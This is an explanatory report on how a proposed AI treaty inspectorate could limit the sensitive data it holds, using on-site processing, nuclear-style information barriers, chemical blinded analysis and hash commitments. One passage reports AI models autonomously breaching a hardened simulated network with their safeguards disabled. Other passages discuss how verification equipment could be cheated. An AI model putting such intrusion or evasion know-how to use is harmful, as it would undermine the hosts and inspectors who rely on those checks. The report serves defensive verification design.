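# Limiting the Sensitive Data an AI Treaty Inspectorate Holds: On-Site Processing, Information Barriers and Split Keys

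## What an AI treaty inspectorate would collect, and why holding it is a risk

An AI treaty inspectorate is a proposed body that would check whether states comply with an international agreement on artificial intelligence. It would work mainly at data centers, where companies and governments use specialized chips to train and run large AI models. No such inspectorate exists as of December 2026, but researchers have worked out in some detail what one would need to measure. Much of that material would be worth stealing: the models, the data used to train them, customers' requests, and details of how armed forces use AI.

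States may therefore hesitate to let inspectors in even when they intend to comply. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that demonstrates compliance may also make a state less secure. They consider it the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. Several designs are meant to ease the tradeoff by keeping most of the sensitive material out of the inspectorate's hands, though this usually leaves inspectors with less evidence.

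These designs all have two parties. The host is the state or company whose AI facility the inspectorate monitors. The inspectorate is the body that checks compliance, which could be an international agency or a branch of a rival government. Many papers instead call them the "prover" and the "verifier", terms that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes from computer security.

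### What a treaty might require

One commonly discussed rule is a limit on training, the long computation that produces a model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how inspectors could confirm that no data center is training a model with more than an agreed number of operations. Other rules cover what happens to a model afterwards. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya (2026) lists sample rules for an agreement between rival states. Developers would report their models during and after training, nobody could deploy a model that wasn't on an approved list, and certain uses, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns, would be banned. Baker and colleagues add possible restrictions on models specialized for military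 use.

How much an inspectorate has to see depends largely on the rule it enforces. Checking a limit on training is in large part accounting. The host lists what its chips did, and inspectors test the list and check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. A ban on particular uses requires much more intrusive inspection, because an approved model looks the same from the outside whether its work is permitted or forbidden. Cankaya considers forbidden use the hardest violation to catch and argues that totals, such as the number of operations used in training, are little help in detecting it. Cankaya instead proposes collecting evidence that identifies each pass of data through a model.

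Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, and four include measuring devices outside the chips. Inspectors could begin visits now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but visits take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The equipment for continuous monitoring is much less mature. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies still need to be built or stress-tested, and Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today but could after about five years of serious effort.

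### From power readings to prompts

Monitoring data are what treaty equipment records at a facility. Even basic facts about a site have some value to a rival. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that location or computing capacity alone could reveal strategically sensitive information.

A thief who stole an archive of power readings could probably learn when a host trains and for how long, though not what the model is or what anyone asked it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of its current while the chip trained a small model, answered requests or sat idle. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of the permitted work, which was answering requests and idling. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that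 contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which short bursts of training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. The experiment covered only one chip and one small model, and it did not include a host that adjusts its disguise after studying the detector.

Cameras and entry records can put data center employees at risk. Cankaya proposes that the inspectorate continuously monitor who enters or leaves a data center and which devices they handle there. An intelligence service that obtained these records could identify the employees with access to the most valuable machines and try to recruit or blackmail them.

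Network traffic is even more sensitive, because it can contain the work itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every link between a data center and the outside world. Traffic usually arrives encrypted, which means it is scrambled so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The gateway could sit just past the point where the data center decrypts the traffic, so customers' requests and the model's answers would pass through it in readable form. The inspectorate would therefore receive only hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data that change if the data change. The gateway is a design specification, and its designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Other proposals place taps on the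 links between chips inside the data center, where the traffic during training includes updates to the model.

Model weights, code, training data and prompts are the most valuable material an inspectorate might collect, and a thorough check may require them. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware without paying to train it, and could also train the safeguards out of the copy. Code and training data would help a competitor reproduce the host's methods. Prompts, the requests that users send to a model, expose the users as well as the host. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for work involving state secrets, and that future treaties may have to cover even this work. A rival who obtained a log of prompts from such work could learn what a government is planning or what it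 does not know.

### Three uses for the same data

An inspectorate would need data to notice a possible violation, determine what happened, and convince others of its finding. Reducing the data affects some of these uses more than others.

Noticing a possible violation requires the least data. An alarm is enough, and the equipment that raises it could in principle discard the underlying readings at once. But an alarm alone is weak evidence, because it may be false. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. If each chip in a site of 10,000 produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would face more than 1,100 of them an hour. A real system would presumably pool its readings and use a stricter threshold, but inspectors would still need to look more closely to explain some alarms.

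Cankaya points out that a technical mismatch does not reveal its own cause. The host may have cheated, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software may have misjudged an unusual case. A host has less reason to fear getting caught if it can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but an inspectorate that treats every bug as cheating will soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a procedure in which the host discloses more and more until they can attribute the anomaly to error or malice. Inspectors therefore need much more detail once a suspicion arises, and somebody must have kept that detail until then.

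The alarm may also never sound. Kimpson tested what happens when a host secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording samples of its permitted work. Mixing a minute and a half of training into about 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely. The detector also raised no false alarms on permitted work that might have revealed the problem. An inspectorate that later discovered the trick could reanalyse its readings only if it had kept the raw data, not just a list of alarms.

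Convincing others of a violation takes the most evidence, because they were not at the inspection. Baker and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance with nuclear agreements but leaves enforcement to states, referring apparent violations to them mainly through the UN Security Council. An AI inspectorate that worked the same way would have to persuade governments that may be allied with the accused host, or that remember intelligence failures such as the claims about Iraqi weapons. If it holds just a verdict, it can only ask them to trust the equipment that produced the verdict, and a host that disputes the finding will say the equipment is unreliable.

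### Why an inspectorate should expect a breach

Hackers and spies have already targeted international inspectorates. On April 13, 2018, Dutch military intelligence disrupted an operation against the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague by a team from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. Around that time the OPCW was checking Britain's identification of the nerve agent used in the Salisbury poisoning. The UK government's *Minister for Europe statement* attributes that attack to serving GRU officers, so the GRU had a direct stake in the result. In 2012, hackers published the contact details of more than 100 scientists, taken from a server that the IAEA had shut down some time before, as DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012) reported. Nobody had wiped the server,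 according to Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012). The hackers claimed access to highly sensitive material, but the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, was confident that they had not obtained information from inspections. Neither case is a confirmed theft of inspection records, but the IAEA's old server shows that data remain exposed for as long as they exist, whether or not anyone still needs them.

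AI has since made such intrusions cheaper. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had spent five months building and securing the network and, unlike in earlier tests, had left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The conditions favored the models, because the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, a setup error gave them extra initial access, and no human team was defending the network. An inspectorate would have defenders, but its adversaries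 would include states with their own models and much larger budgets, and it would need to keep them out for the life of a treaty. It seems safer to assume that someone will eventually get in, and to limit what they would find.

The inspectorate itself might also try to steal the host's secrets. In the worst case that Cankaya plans for, the inspecting side is a rival government working with its own companies, and it wants the host's weights, code and training data. Better security around the inspectorate's archive would not protect the host in that case. Ordinary encryption would not help either, because an inspectorate that can read its own archive must have access to the key, and anyone who breaks in may get access too. An international agency would hold the secrets of several rival states in one place, which would make it a more valuable target than any single host.

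### Three families of design

Proposals for limiting what an inspectorate holds fall into three groups, which differ mainly in where the readable records are kept. All of them are still only proposals for AI treaties, though engineers have prototyped some of the parts.

In one family of approaches, the host keeps the records and gives the inspectorate only their hashes. These hashes serve as commitments, letting inspectors check later that the records have not been changed. An intruder at the inspectorate would find only hashes, but the inspectorate depends on the host to keep the original records and produce them on demand.

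Another approach is to process the data inside the facility and release only a verdict. Equipment that both sides have examined takes in the secret material and gives one of a few short answers agreed on beforehand, such as "compliant" or "not compliant". This approach is modeled on devices used in nuclear arms control to test a warhead without showing inspectors its design.

The third option is to keep complete records in encrypted form and split the decryption key among the host, the inspectorate and perhaps outside parties, so that none of them can read the records alone. This preserves more evidence, but it also leaves more to steal if enough key holders collude or are compromised in the same attack.

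A treaty could combine these approaches. In Cankaya's proposed system, which has not been built, the host keeps the readable records and the inspectorate gets signed hashes. The inspectorate then picks records at random, and the host must enter them into an isolated set of computers that outputs only the answer both sides agreed to release.

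## How information barriers work in nuclear warhead inspections

Since the late 1980s, nuclear arms control researchers have worked on ways for inspectors to confirm that a sealed container holds a real nuclear warhead without learning secrets of its design. Any measurement good enough to confirm this would also reveal those secrets, so they developed the information barrier, a combination of equipment and procedures that takes the secret measurement and releases only an agreed, non-secret result. Engineers have built and tested many prototypes, so the field offers far more practical experience than the AI proposals do.

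### Why a warhead is hard to confirm

US-Russian treaties largely avoided the problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. Inspectors under START and New START used radiation detectors only to check that certain objects were not nuclear. They never measured a warhead, as Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues note in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*. New START, which expired in February 2026, never counted warheads in storage, according to Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*. A treaty that covered stored warheads, or required states to dismantle them, would need a way to tell a real warhead from a dummy.

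Radiation is the obvious evidence that an object is a warhead, because warheads contain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which give off gamma rays and neutrons. A detector can sort the gamma rays by energy into a spectrum, which depends on the type, amount and arrangement of the material (Kütt and Glaser, 2019, *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*). A rival could therefore use the spectrum to work out parts of the design. The host may also have a legal reason to withhold the spectrum. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) warn in a working paper on their joint research that unrestricted access to warheads would breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as well as expose national secrets.

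An early proposal came from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. In *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*, Sastre (1988) imagined an impartial inspector who examines everything, tells colleagues only yes or no, and then has all memory of the visit erased. Sastre called this scenario totally unrealistic and proposed replacing the inspector with a machine. The machine would make the full measurement, display only what both sides had agreed on, and retain nothing.

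### Attributes: checking agreed properties

Many information barriers check a short list of properties, called attributes, that a genuine item should have. The measured value is secret, but the two sides agree openly on a threshold. MacArthur, in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers*, describes equipment inside the barrier that compares the value with the threshold and turns on a green light if the item matches the host's declaration or a red one if it does not.

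The United States demonstrated a system of this kind to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos National Laboratory in August 2000. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) describes how it worked. The operators placed a sealed container inside a shielded enclosure, where two germanium detectors recorded gamma rays and a third instrument counted neutrons. Small computers analyzed each detector's data. Another computer combined the results, compared them with the thresholds and sent only yes-or-no answers to the display. If anyone opened the enclosure, a watchdog circuit cut the power, which erased the data held in memory.

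The system checked six attributes in about an hour:

- The item contained plutonium.
- The plutonium was weapons-grade, with less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239.
- There was more than 500 grams of it.
- Its age since chemical separation matched the declaration.
- It was not plutonium oxide.
- It was symmetrical to within 15%.

The demonstration included a real US nuclear weapon component. White considers the demonstration very successful and concludes that it met the host's security requirements.

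Inspectors learn that an item contains more than 500 grams of plutonium, but not how much more. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) warns that such attributes may themselves be sensitive, because they have to describe real warheads. The host therefore has reason to prefer loose thresholds. There can also be a technical reason for them. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) reports that one portable device could confirm plutonium mass with high confidence, but that the threshold might have to be well below the true mass.

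Loose thresholds make cheating easier. A host with spare weapons-grade plutonium could cast a symmetrical piece of metal, pass all six tests with it, and keep the warhead it claimed to be dismantling. Partly for this reason, Philippe, Glaser and colleagues (2014), in *Resolving the Information Barrier Dilemma*, consider comparison with a known warhead more robust.

### Templates: comparing with a reference item

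In template matching, the equipment first measures an item that both sides accept as genuine and stores the result as a template. It then measures other items and reports whether they match.

Sandia National Laboratories, another US weapons laboratory, developed the best-known example, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), by 2001. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes two small computers in a welded steel case, separated by a steel plate. The "red" computer handles the secret spectrum, and the operator interacts only with the "black" one. During a measurement, the two computers exchange only numbered messages through pinholes in the plate, and the black computer displays a fixed text for each number.

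To make a template, the red computer subtracts the background radiation and reduces the spectrum to 17 energy groups. It then adds a digital signature, which would fail verification if anyone altered the template. The signing key depends on random numbers from both the host and the inspectors, so neither can work it out alone. When a new item arrives, the red computer checks the signature and compares the item's readings with the template. For each energy group, it squares the difference and divides by the variance expected from random noise and normal differences between items. It then in effect averages the results. Two items that differ only in expected ways should score about 1, and TRIS accepts any score below 4.

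In a template system, inspectors learn only that one item resembles another, which can reveal less than a list of attributes. But the template is secret and must be stored safely for as long as inspections continue, whereas an attribute system can erase everything after each item. Signing the template lets the host keep custody of it without being able to swap it unnoticed. Hashes serve a similar purpose in AI proposals.

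The simplest way to fool a template system is to supply a fake reference item, because every matching fake will then pass. Kütt and Glaser suggest that inspectors could watch a randomly chosen warhead being removed from its missile or bomber, since a state is unlikely to deploy dummies. The tolerance must also be tight enough to catch good imitations but loose enough to accept genuine warheads. *Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014) reports that tests at Pantex, the US plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, clearly distinguished different types of weapons and components but not individual items of the same type. Tewell adds that setting a reliable tolerance would require measuring many similar and different items, and leaves open how the two sides would settle a false rejection.

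An information barrier can leak sensitive information even if its only output is a single light. Reinhardt and colleagues simulated an item containing caesium-137 and one of two other radioactive isotopes, where the host wanted to hide which one. The barrier reported "valid" if the radiation count fell within an agreed range. With one range, the result could reveal nearly 0.8 bits about the hidden isotope, where one bit would identify it with certainty. A narrower range revealed very little about the isotope while still giving inspectors a reasonable amount of information about whether the item was legitimate. These figures assume that the inspectors' prior knowledge is whatever makes the leak worst, and they depend heavily on the detector and the items. Still, two parties could use the same method to calculate how much a proposed verdict would reveal before agreeing to it.

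### Certification and authentication

The host and the inspectors both have to trust the machine. Certification assures the host that the machine leaks nothing secret, and authentication assures the inspectors that its light reflects what is actually in the container.

Authentication or certification would be fairly easy to achieve alone, according to *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012). They conflict because each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private. An inspector who examined it last could add a transmitter, and a host who examined it last could add a switch that turns the light green.

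Sastre's solution was to let each side control the equipment when that side had the most to lose. A design leak is immediate and permanent, so the host keeps the machine before the measurement and can take it apart to look for hidden transmitters. Discovering cheating a few days late does less harm than a leak, so the inspectors get the machine after the measurement, ship it home under both sides' seals and take it apart too. This only works if the host is sure that the machine has retained nothing. Philippe and colleagues write that hosts would generally refuse to hand over equipment that had measured a classified item.

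MacArthur and colleagues propose examining copies instead. The two sides design the system together and share as much of the building and testing as they can, and the host then certifies several identical units. Inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take at least one other home, where they can test it however they like. Suppose there are ten units and the host has tampered with one. If the inspectors use one and dismantle the other nine, there is a 90% chance that they dismantle the altered unit. Tampering with more units would make discovery more likely. But inspectors have to recognize the alteration, and they must make sure that nobody swaps the chosen unit before the measurement. MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that the practicalities of random selection are not well understood.

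Tolk (2007) warns in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* that ordinary testing cannot detect a "hidden switch", a feature that makes equipment work correctly in tests but give false results in use. Tolk recommends buying parts anonymously where possible, so that an adversary won't know which to alter. For TRIS, Sandia added a way to check the software without opening the case. Inspectors enter a number of their choice, and each TRIS computer calculates a hash from that number and its own software. The result must match the one from an identical unit whose software the inspectors trust. They can also scan the case for about ten minutes to look for drilled holes and to confirm its identity from the crystal pattern in its welds.

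In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024) propose a newer Sandia design in which the host supplies the hardware that handles secret data and the inspectors supply the firmware, the built-in software that runs on it. Each side also brings its own computer to receive the result. The inspectors then know what the program does, and the host knows that the hardware cannot send secrets out. The inspectors would still have to trust that the host's hardware runs their program faithfully.

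### What the prototypes did

Brookhaven built Sastre's concept, CIVET, in the early 1990s. It had a germanium detector, a custom circuit board with no operating system, and no memory except four removable cards. As Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues (2001) explain in *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements*, one card held the program and another, supplied by the inspectors, held data for checking every instruction before it ran. If an instruction failed the check, the machine stopped. Brookhaven used CIVET on warheads and their components in US exercises and demonstrations, according to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*.

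Russian specialists later reviewed the design. They liked its simple hardware, detailed documentation and lack of an operating system, but objected that it used commercial software libraries whose workings they could not examine. They also listed ways to cheat, some of which had little to do with the computer. A host could swap the object, or aim a hidden radioactive source at the detector through a wall. A radioactive label on the container could also secretly trigger doctored software to give a false result.

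The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked together on attribute systems from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. This led to AVNG, a system that US and Russian specialists designed jointly and Russia built at its weapons laboratory in Sarov. Its three lights showed whether plutonium was present, whether its mass was above 2 kilograms, and whether its isotope ratio was weapons-grade.

*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes the system's three-day trial in June 2009. The operators measured three plutonium samples of known composition and a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The lights were correct every time. When the operators opened a door in secure mode, cut the power or pressed the emergency stop, the system shut down as intended. They did not run a fourth sample, which was at the limits for both mass and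 isotope ratio and would have been the hardest to judge. But *Testing the AVNG* reports that the developers had tested the thresholds before the demonstration.

The American observers never saw the machine at work in person. Each afternoon, they watched video of that morning's measurements in a conference room outside the secure area. To check that the video was genuine, they telephoned the operators and asked them to do things such as smile and wave at the camera. Each morning they also handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, that had to appear in that day's recording. These checks were good evidence that the recording was fresh, but they could not show whether the electronics contained a hidden switch.

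Britain and Norway began working on the problem in 2007, in the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. In a June 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb and the British playing inspectors from an imaginary state without nuclear weapons. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the bomb's nuclear material. The two countries had jointly designed a detector, and each had built a copy. The detector showed a green light for cobalt-60 and a red one otherwise, then deleted its data. Both copies worked, but the host supplied all the equipment for the secure area, and the inspectors did not authenticate it during the exercise. A later prototype measured plutonium isotopes.

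A US system built between 2005 and 2008 ran on Windows XP, on the theory that neither side would have tampered with a mass-market product. White concludes that this made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* reports that one TRIS component handling the spectrum sat outside the protected case, and that a chip inside it held data that the software check did not cover. Sandia completed a second version of TRIS in 2011 and was presenting a third by 2024, according to *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024).

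### Why nobody trusts the electronics

No arms control treaty has used any of these systems to inspect warheads. The nearest equivalents are domestic checks and exercises between allies. Seager and colleagues report that the Pantex plant has used template measurements since 1994 to identify plutonium cores in containers, but there the United States was checking its own stock. The United States and Britain have held increasingly realistic dismantlement exercises (US Department of Energy, 2017), but a 1958 agreement lets them share nuclear weapons secrets, so a mistake would have done much less harm than one in front of a rival.

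Kütt and Glaser set two conditions for success. The host must be willing to let the equipment measure classified items, and inspectors must have high confidence in the result, which may require examining the equipment afterwards. They conclude that no system had met both conditions after thirty years of research, and blame a lack of trust in the electronics. Because inspectors cannot examine the warhead directly, they have to examine the machine instead, and modern chips are extremely hard to examine. Kowitt and colleagues note that a barrier may contain chips with millions of components about 50 nanometers across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Philippe and colleagues cite research showing that a manufacturer could sabotage individual transistors by changing their chemical treatment, a change that the inspection methods of the time could not reliably detect.

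One response is to use much simpler electronics. Kütt and Glaser, working with Princeton University's arms control program, built a template system around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip, and hobbyists have mapped its entire circuit. They also argue that nobody in the 1970s would have hidden a flaw in a processor to defeat future warhead inspections. The device sorts about 262,000 gamma rays into 12 energy bands and compares them with a template. In tests on small laboratory sources, not warheads, it could detect subtle differences between sources in two to three minutes, and its spectrum was almost identical to that of a modern instrument. But the computer also relies on two newly designed circuit cards, one of which contains a commercial power supply module.

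Kowitt and colleagues went further and eliminated digital electronics. Their system has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and single transistors, that inspectors can X-ray or test one by one. Only 15 of the parts carry the raw signal. The system fires pulses of neutrons through an object and counts those that arrive within agreed time windows, which correspond to energies that particular isotopes absorb. In tests at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the counts for highly enriched uranium were consistent between runs and differed from those for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake warhead. The researchers caution that someone could still substitute a doctored component. They also have not worked out how to authenticate the detector, the power supply or the neutron source.

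An AI inspectorate could not simplify its equipment this much. An Apple IIe can compare 12 numbers, but rerunning even a small part of a modern AI workload takes the kind of chips that inspectors find hardest to check. The evaluation room proposed for AI treaties, an isolated set of computers at the host's site, would therefore be harder to authenticate than the equipment used for warheads.

### Measurements that never record the secret

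Another approach is to design the measurement so that the secret never appears in the data. It adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to physical objects.

Philippe and colleagues illustrate the idea with marbles. Alice has two cups with the same number of marbles, somewhere between 1 and 100, and wants to prove that they match without revealing the number. She prepares two buckets, each holding 100 marbles minus the number in a cup. Bob decides which cup to pour into which bucket and then counts the marbles in both. If Alice is honest, he finds 100 in each bucket and doesn't learn how many were in the cups. If the cups differ, she can fill each bucket to suit a particular cup, but Bob has at least an even chance of pouring the cups into the wrong buckets. After five rounds, a cheating Alice has at most a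 one in 32 chance of escaping detection.

A neutron source irradiates a reference warhead and then the item under inspection, and detectors on the far side record how many neutrons pass through each. The detectors can be vials of gel in which neutrons create visible bubbles, so they need no electronics. The host secretly preloads two sets of detectors with bubbles that form a negative of the expected image, and the inspectors choose which set to use with which item. If the items match, every detector should end up with about the same agreed total of bubbles, leaving the image blank.

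Random noise could in principle reveal the secret, because a count's random variation depends on its size. The host therefore preloads noisy values too. Preloaded and measured counts both follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events, and so does their sum. An agreed total of *N* therefore always has a typical variation of √*N*, however much of it the host preloaded. With a total of 1,000, that is about 32 counts, or 3%. Simulations by Philippe and colleagues suggest that 1,000 can be enough to show that someone has removed or replaced a large amount of material. Smaller changes are hidden by the noise unless the measurement runs longer.

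A successful measurement leaves nothing secret in the detectors, so inspectors can examine them afterwards. Most hosts would not allow this with an information barrier. If the items differ, however, the image may show part of a design. Philippe and colleagues see this as an added reason not to cheat, but an honest host that mixed up its detectors could accidentally reveal secrets about a real warhead. The method also shares the main weakness of templates, since two identical fakes would match. Princeton researchers later reported a physical version in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016).

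Sandia's CONFIDANTE compares two objects using the neutrons they emit themselves. A neutron detector sits between the objects, surrounded by a rotating mask. The pattern on one side of the mask is the reverse of that on the other, so the mask lets through from one object whatever it blocks from the other. If the objects are identical, the neutron count stays steady as the mask turns. A count above or below the agreed limits indicates a difference. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) report successful tests with both matching and non-matching objects. They present their procedures as steps toward acceptance in nuclear facilities, so the system has not yet been used in real inspections.

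In a third version, the host places a filter of nuclear material, of undisclosed thickness, in the neutron beam, so inspectors can measure only the warhead and filter combined. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* demonstrates the method experimentally. Inspectors can still calculate an upper limit on the warhead's contents by assuming the filter is empty, but the study finds that 1 to 2 kilograms of plutonium in the filter would make this limit useless to them. Kowitt and colleagues combine such a filter with their analog electronics, so even the few counts inspectors see reflect both the warhead and the filter.

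All these methods compare physical objects, so they would not work directly on AI records. The closest counterpart for records is the mathematical form of zero-knowledge proof.

### Restricted analysis in chemical inspections

The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, provides a second precedent, this one in practical use. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows its inspectors to take samples at industrial plants, where a full chemical analysis could reveal a company's products and processes. Inspectors have taken samples at some commercial plants since 2006, using a portable instrument that separates a sample into its components and identifies each by the fragments it breaks into. In a restricted or "blinded" mode, the software compares these fragment patterns with a library of chemicals relevant to the convention and displays only the matches. Inspectors learn whether a listed chemical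 is present but little about the rest of the sample.

This is easier than inspecting a warhead because the secrets are mostly commercial, inspectors bring their own approved instrument, and the host can watch the analysis and keep part of each sample. If the result is unclear, the inspectors can send sealed samples to at least two outside laboratories. Warhead inspectors don't have that option after a disputed red light, because they can't send part of the warhead abroad for testing.

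Software restricted to reporting listed chemicals will also miss any chemical that is not on the list. The convention's schedules did not include Novichok nerve agents, the type used in Salisbury in 2018, until 2020. An AI inspectorate that searched records only for agreed signs of a violation would have the same problem with violations nobody had anticipated.

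## Keeping the records with the host and giving the inspectorate only fingerprints

Chemical inspectors can send sealed samples to outside laboratories when a result is unclear. An AI treaty could also preserve the original evidence but leave it with the host. The inspectorate would hold only a hash of each record and could later demand any of the records. Nobody has built such a system for AI, but nuclear inspection rules have long let states keep their most sensitive documents at home.

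### Documents that stay with the state

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the model for inspection agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons. Under paragraph 8, the agency may require only the minimum information it needs. If a state considers some of a facility's design information particularly sensitive, it can ask inspectors to examine that information on the state's premises. The state then doesn't have to send it to the agency, as long as inspectors can readily examine it there again.

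Leaving the documents with the host keeps them out of the agency's archive, but a state could alter them between visits. The risk is tolerable for a nuclear plant because inspectors can walk through the building and compare it with the drawings. They can't check a log of last month's prompts that way, so if the host keeps the log, inspectors need a way to tell later whether it has been changed.

### How a commitment works

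A commitment provides this assurance if it has two properties, which Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) describe in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. It must be hiding, so that nobody can learn the record from it, and binding, so that the host cannot later pass off a different record as the original.

Hash functions can provide both. A hash is typically 256 bits long, whatever the length of the record. Finding a message that matches a given 256-bit hash by brute force would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Finding any two messages with the same hash would take about 2¹²⁸, which is also far beyond any computer.

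Philippe and colleagues applied this to North Korea. The United States wanted a full declaration of the country's nuclear sites, but North Korea had reason to see such a declaration as a target list if talks collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit to the whole list at the start and reveal it one site at a time. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) had earlier explored the idea for warhead stockpiles.

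The list is a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, covering the country. North Korea prepares a commitment for every point, recording either the details of a site or the fact that nothing is there. It hashes these commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. This top hash depends on every entry, and North Korea initially hands over nothing else. To reveal a site later, it supplies that site's entry and the 18 neighboring hashes that lead from the entry to the top. Inspectors recalculate the top hash and compare it with the one they already hold, without learning what is at any other site.

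The grid also helps inspectors check that the list is complete. If the United States suspects activity somewhere, it can name the coordinates, and North Korea must show whether it declared a site there. Inspectors can wait for a scheduled visit if the site was declared and demand a special inspection if it was not.

North Korea could commit to a false list as easily as to a true one, so the scheme still depends on inspectors visiting the sites. Proposals for AI verification try to reduce this problem by having equipment at the data center hash the actual traffic, so the host commits to what passed through the cable and not just to its own account of it.

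### When a hash can be guessed

A hash hides a record only if the record is hard to guess. Scher and Thiergart note that nobody can work backwards from a hash to the original message, but anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches. An inspector who knows that a record is one of ten possibilities can hash all ten and see which one it is. Finding the number of warheads at a site from its hash, for example, would take a fraction of a second.

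The standard remedy is to add a long random number to the record before hashing it. An attacker would then have to guess the number as well, and a 256-bit number has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. The host stores the number with the record and produces both when challenged. Philippe and colleagues include one in each commitment so that inspectors cannot test whether the neighboring hashes they receive belong to empty grid points. They also include a second random number, supplied by the inspectors, which proves that the host prepared the commitment after receiving that number.

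Perry (2025), *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, describes a later system for tracking warheads that hides each detail separately. Every movement or repair of a warhead generates an entry with fields such as time, location and operation. The host adds a different random number to each field, so it can reveal the location without revealing the time. It calculates all these numbers from one secret key so that it doesn't have to store them, but anyone who stole the key could start guessing again. Each entry also contains the hash of the previous one, so nobody can rewrite a warhead's history unnoticed. Perry's group showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

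In the same system, revealing even a few fields can disclose more than intended. If the host reveals that a warhead was undergoing maintenance at the Pantex plant, and also reveals which entry came before that one, inspectors can infer that the warhead was already at Pantex in the earlier entry. The main AI proposals avoid this by sending challenged records to an evaluation room instead of to the inspectors.

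Short pieces of AI text are easy to guess. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of around 200,000. Chat services often send each token to the customer separately. If a gateway also hashed each token separately, an inspectorate could hash the entire vocabulary and match the results against the fingerprints to read the model's answers.

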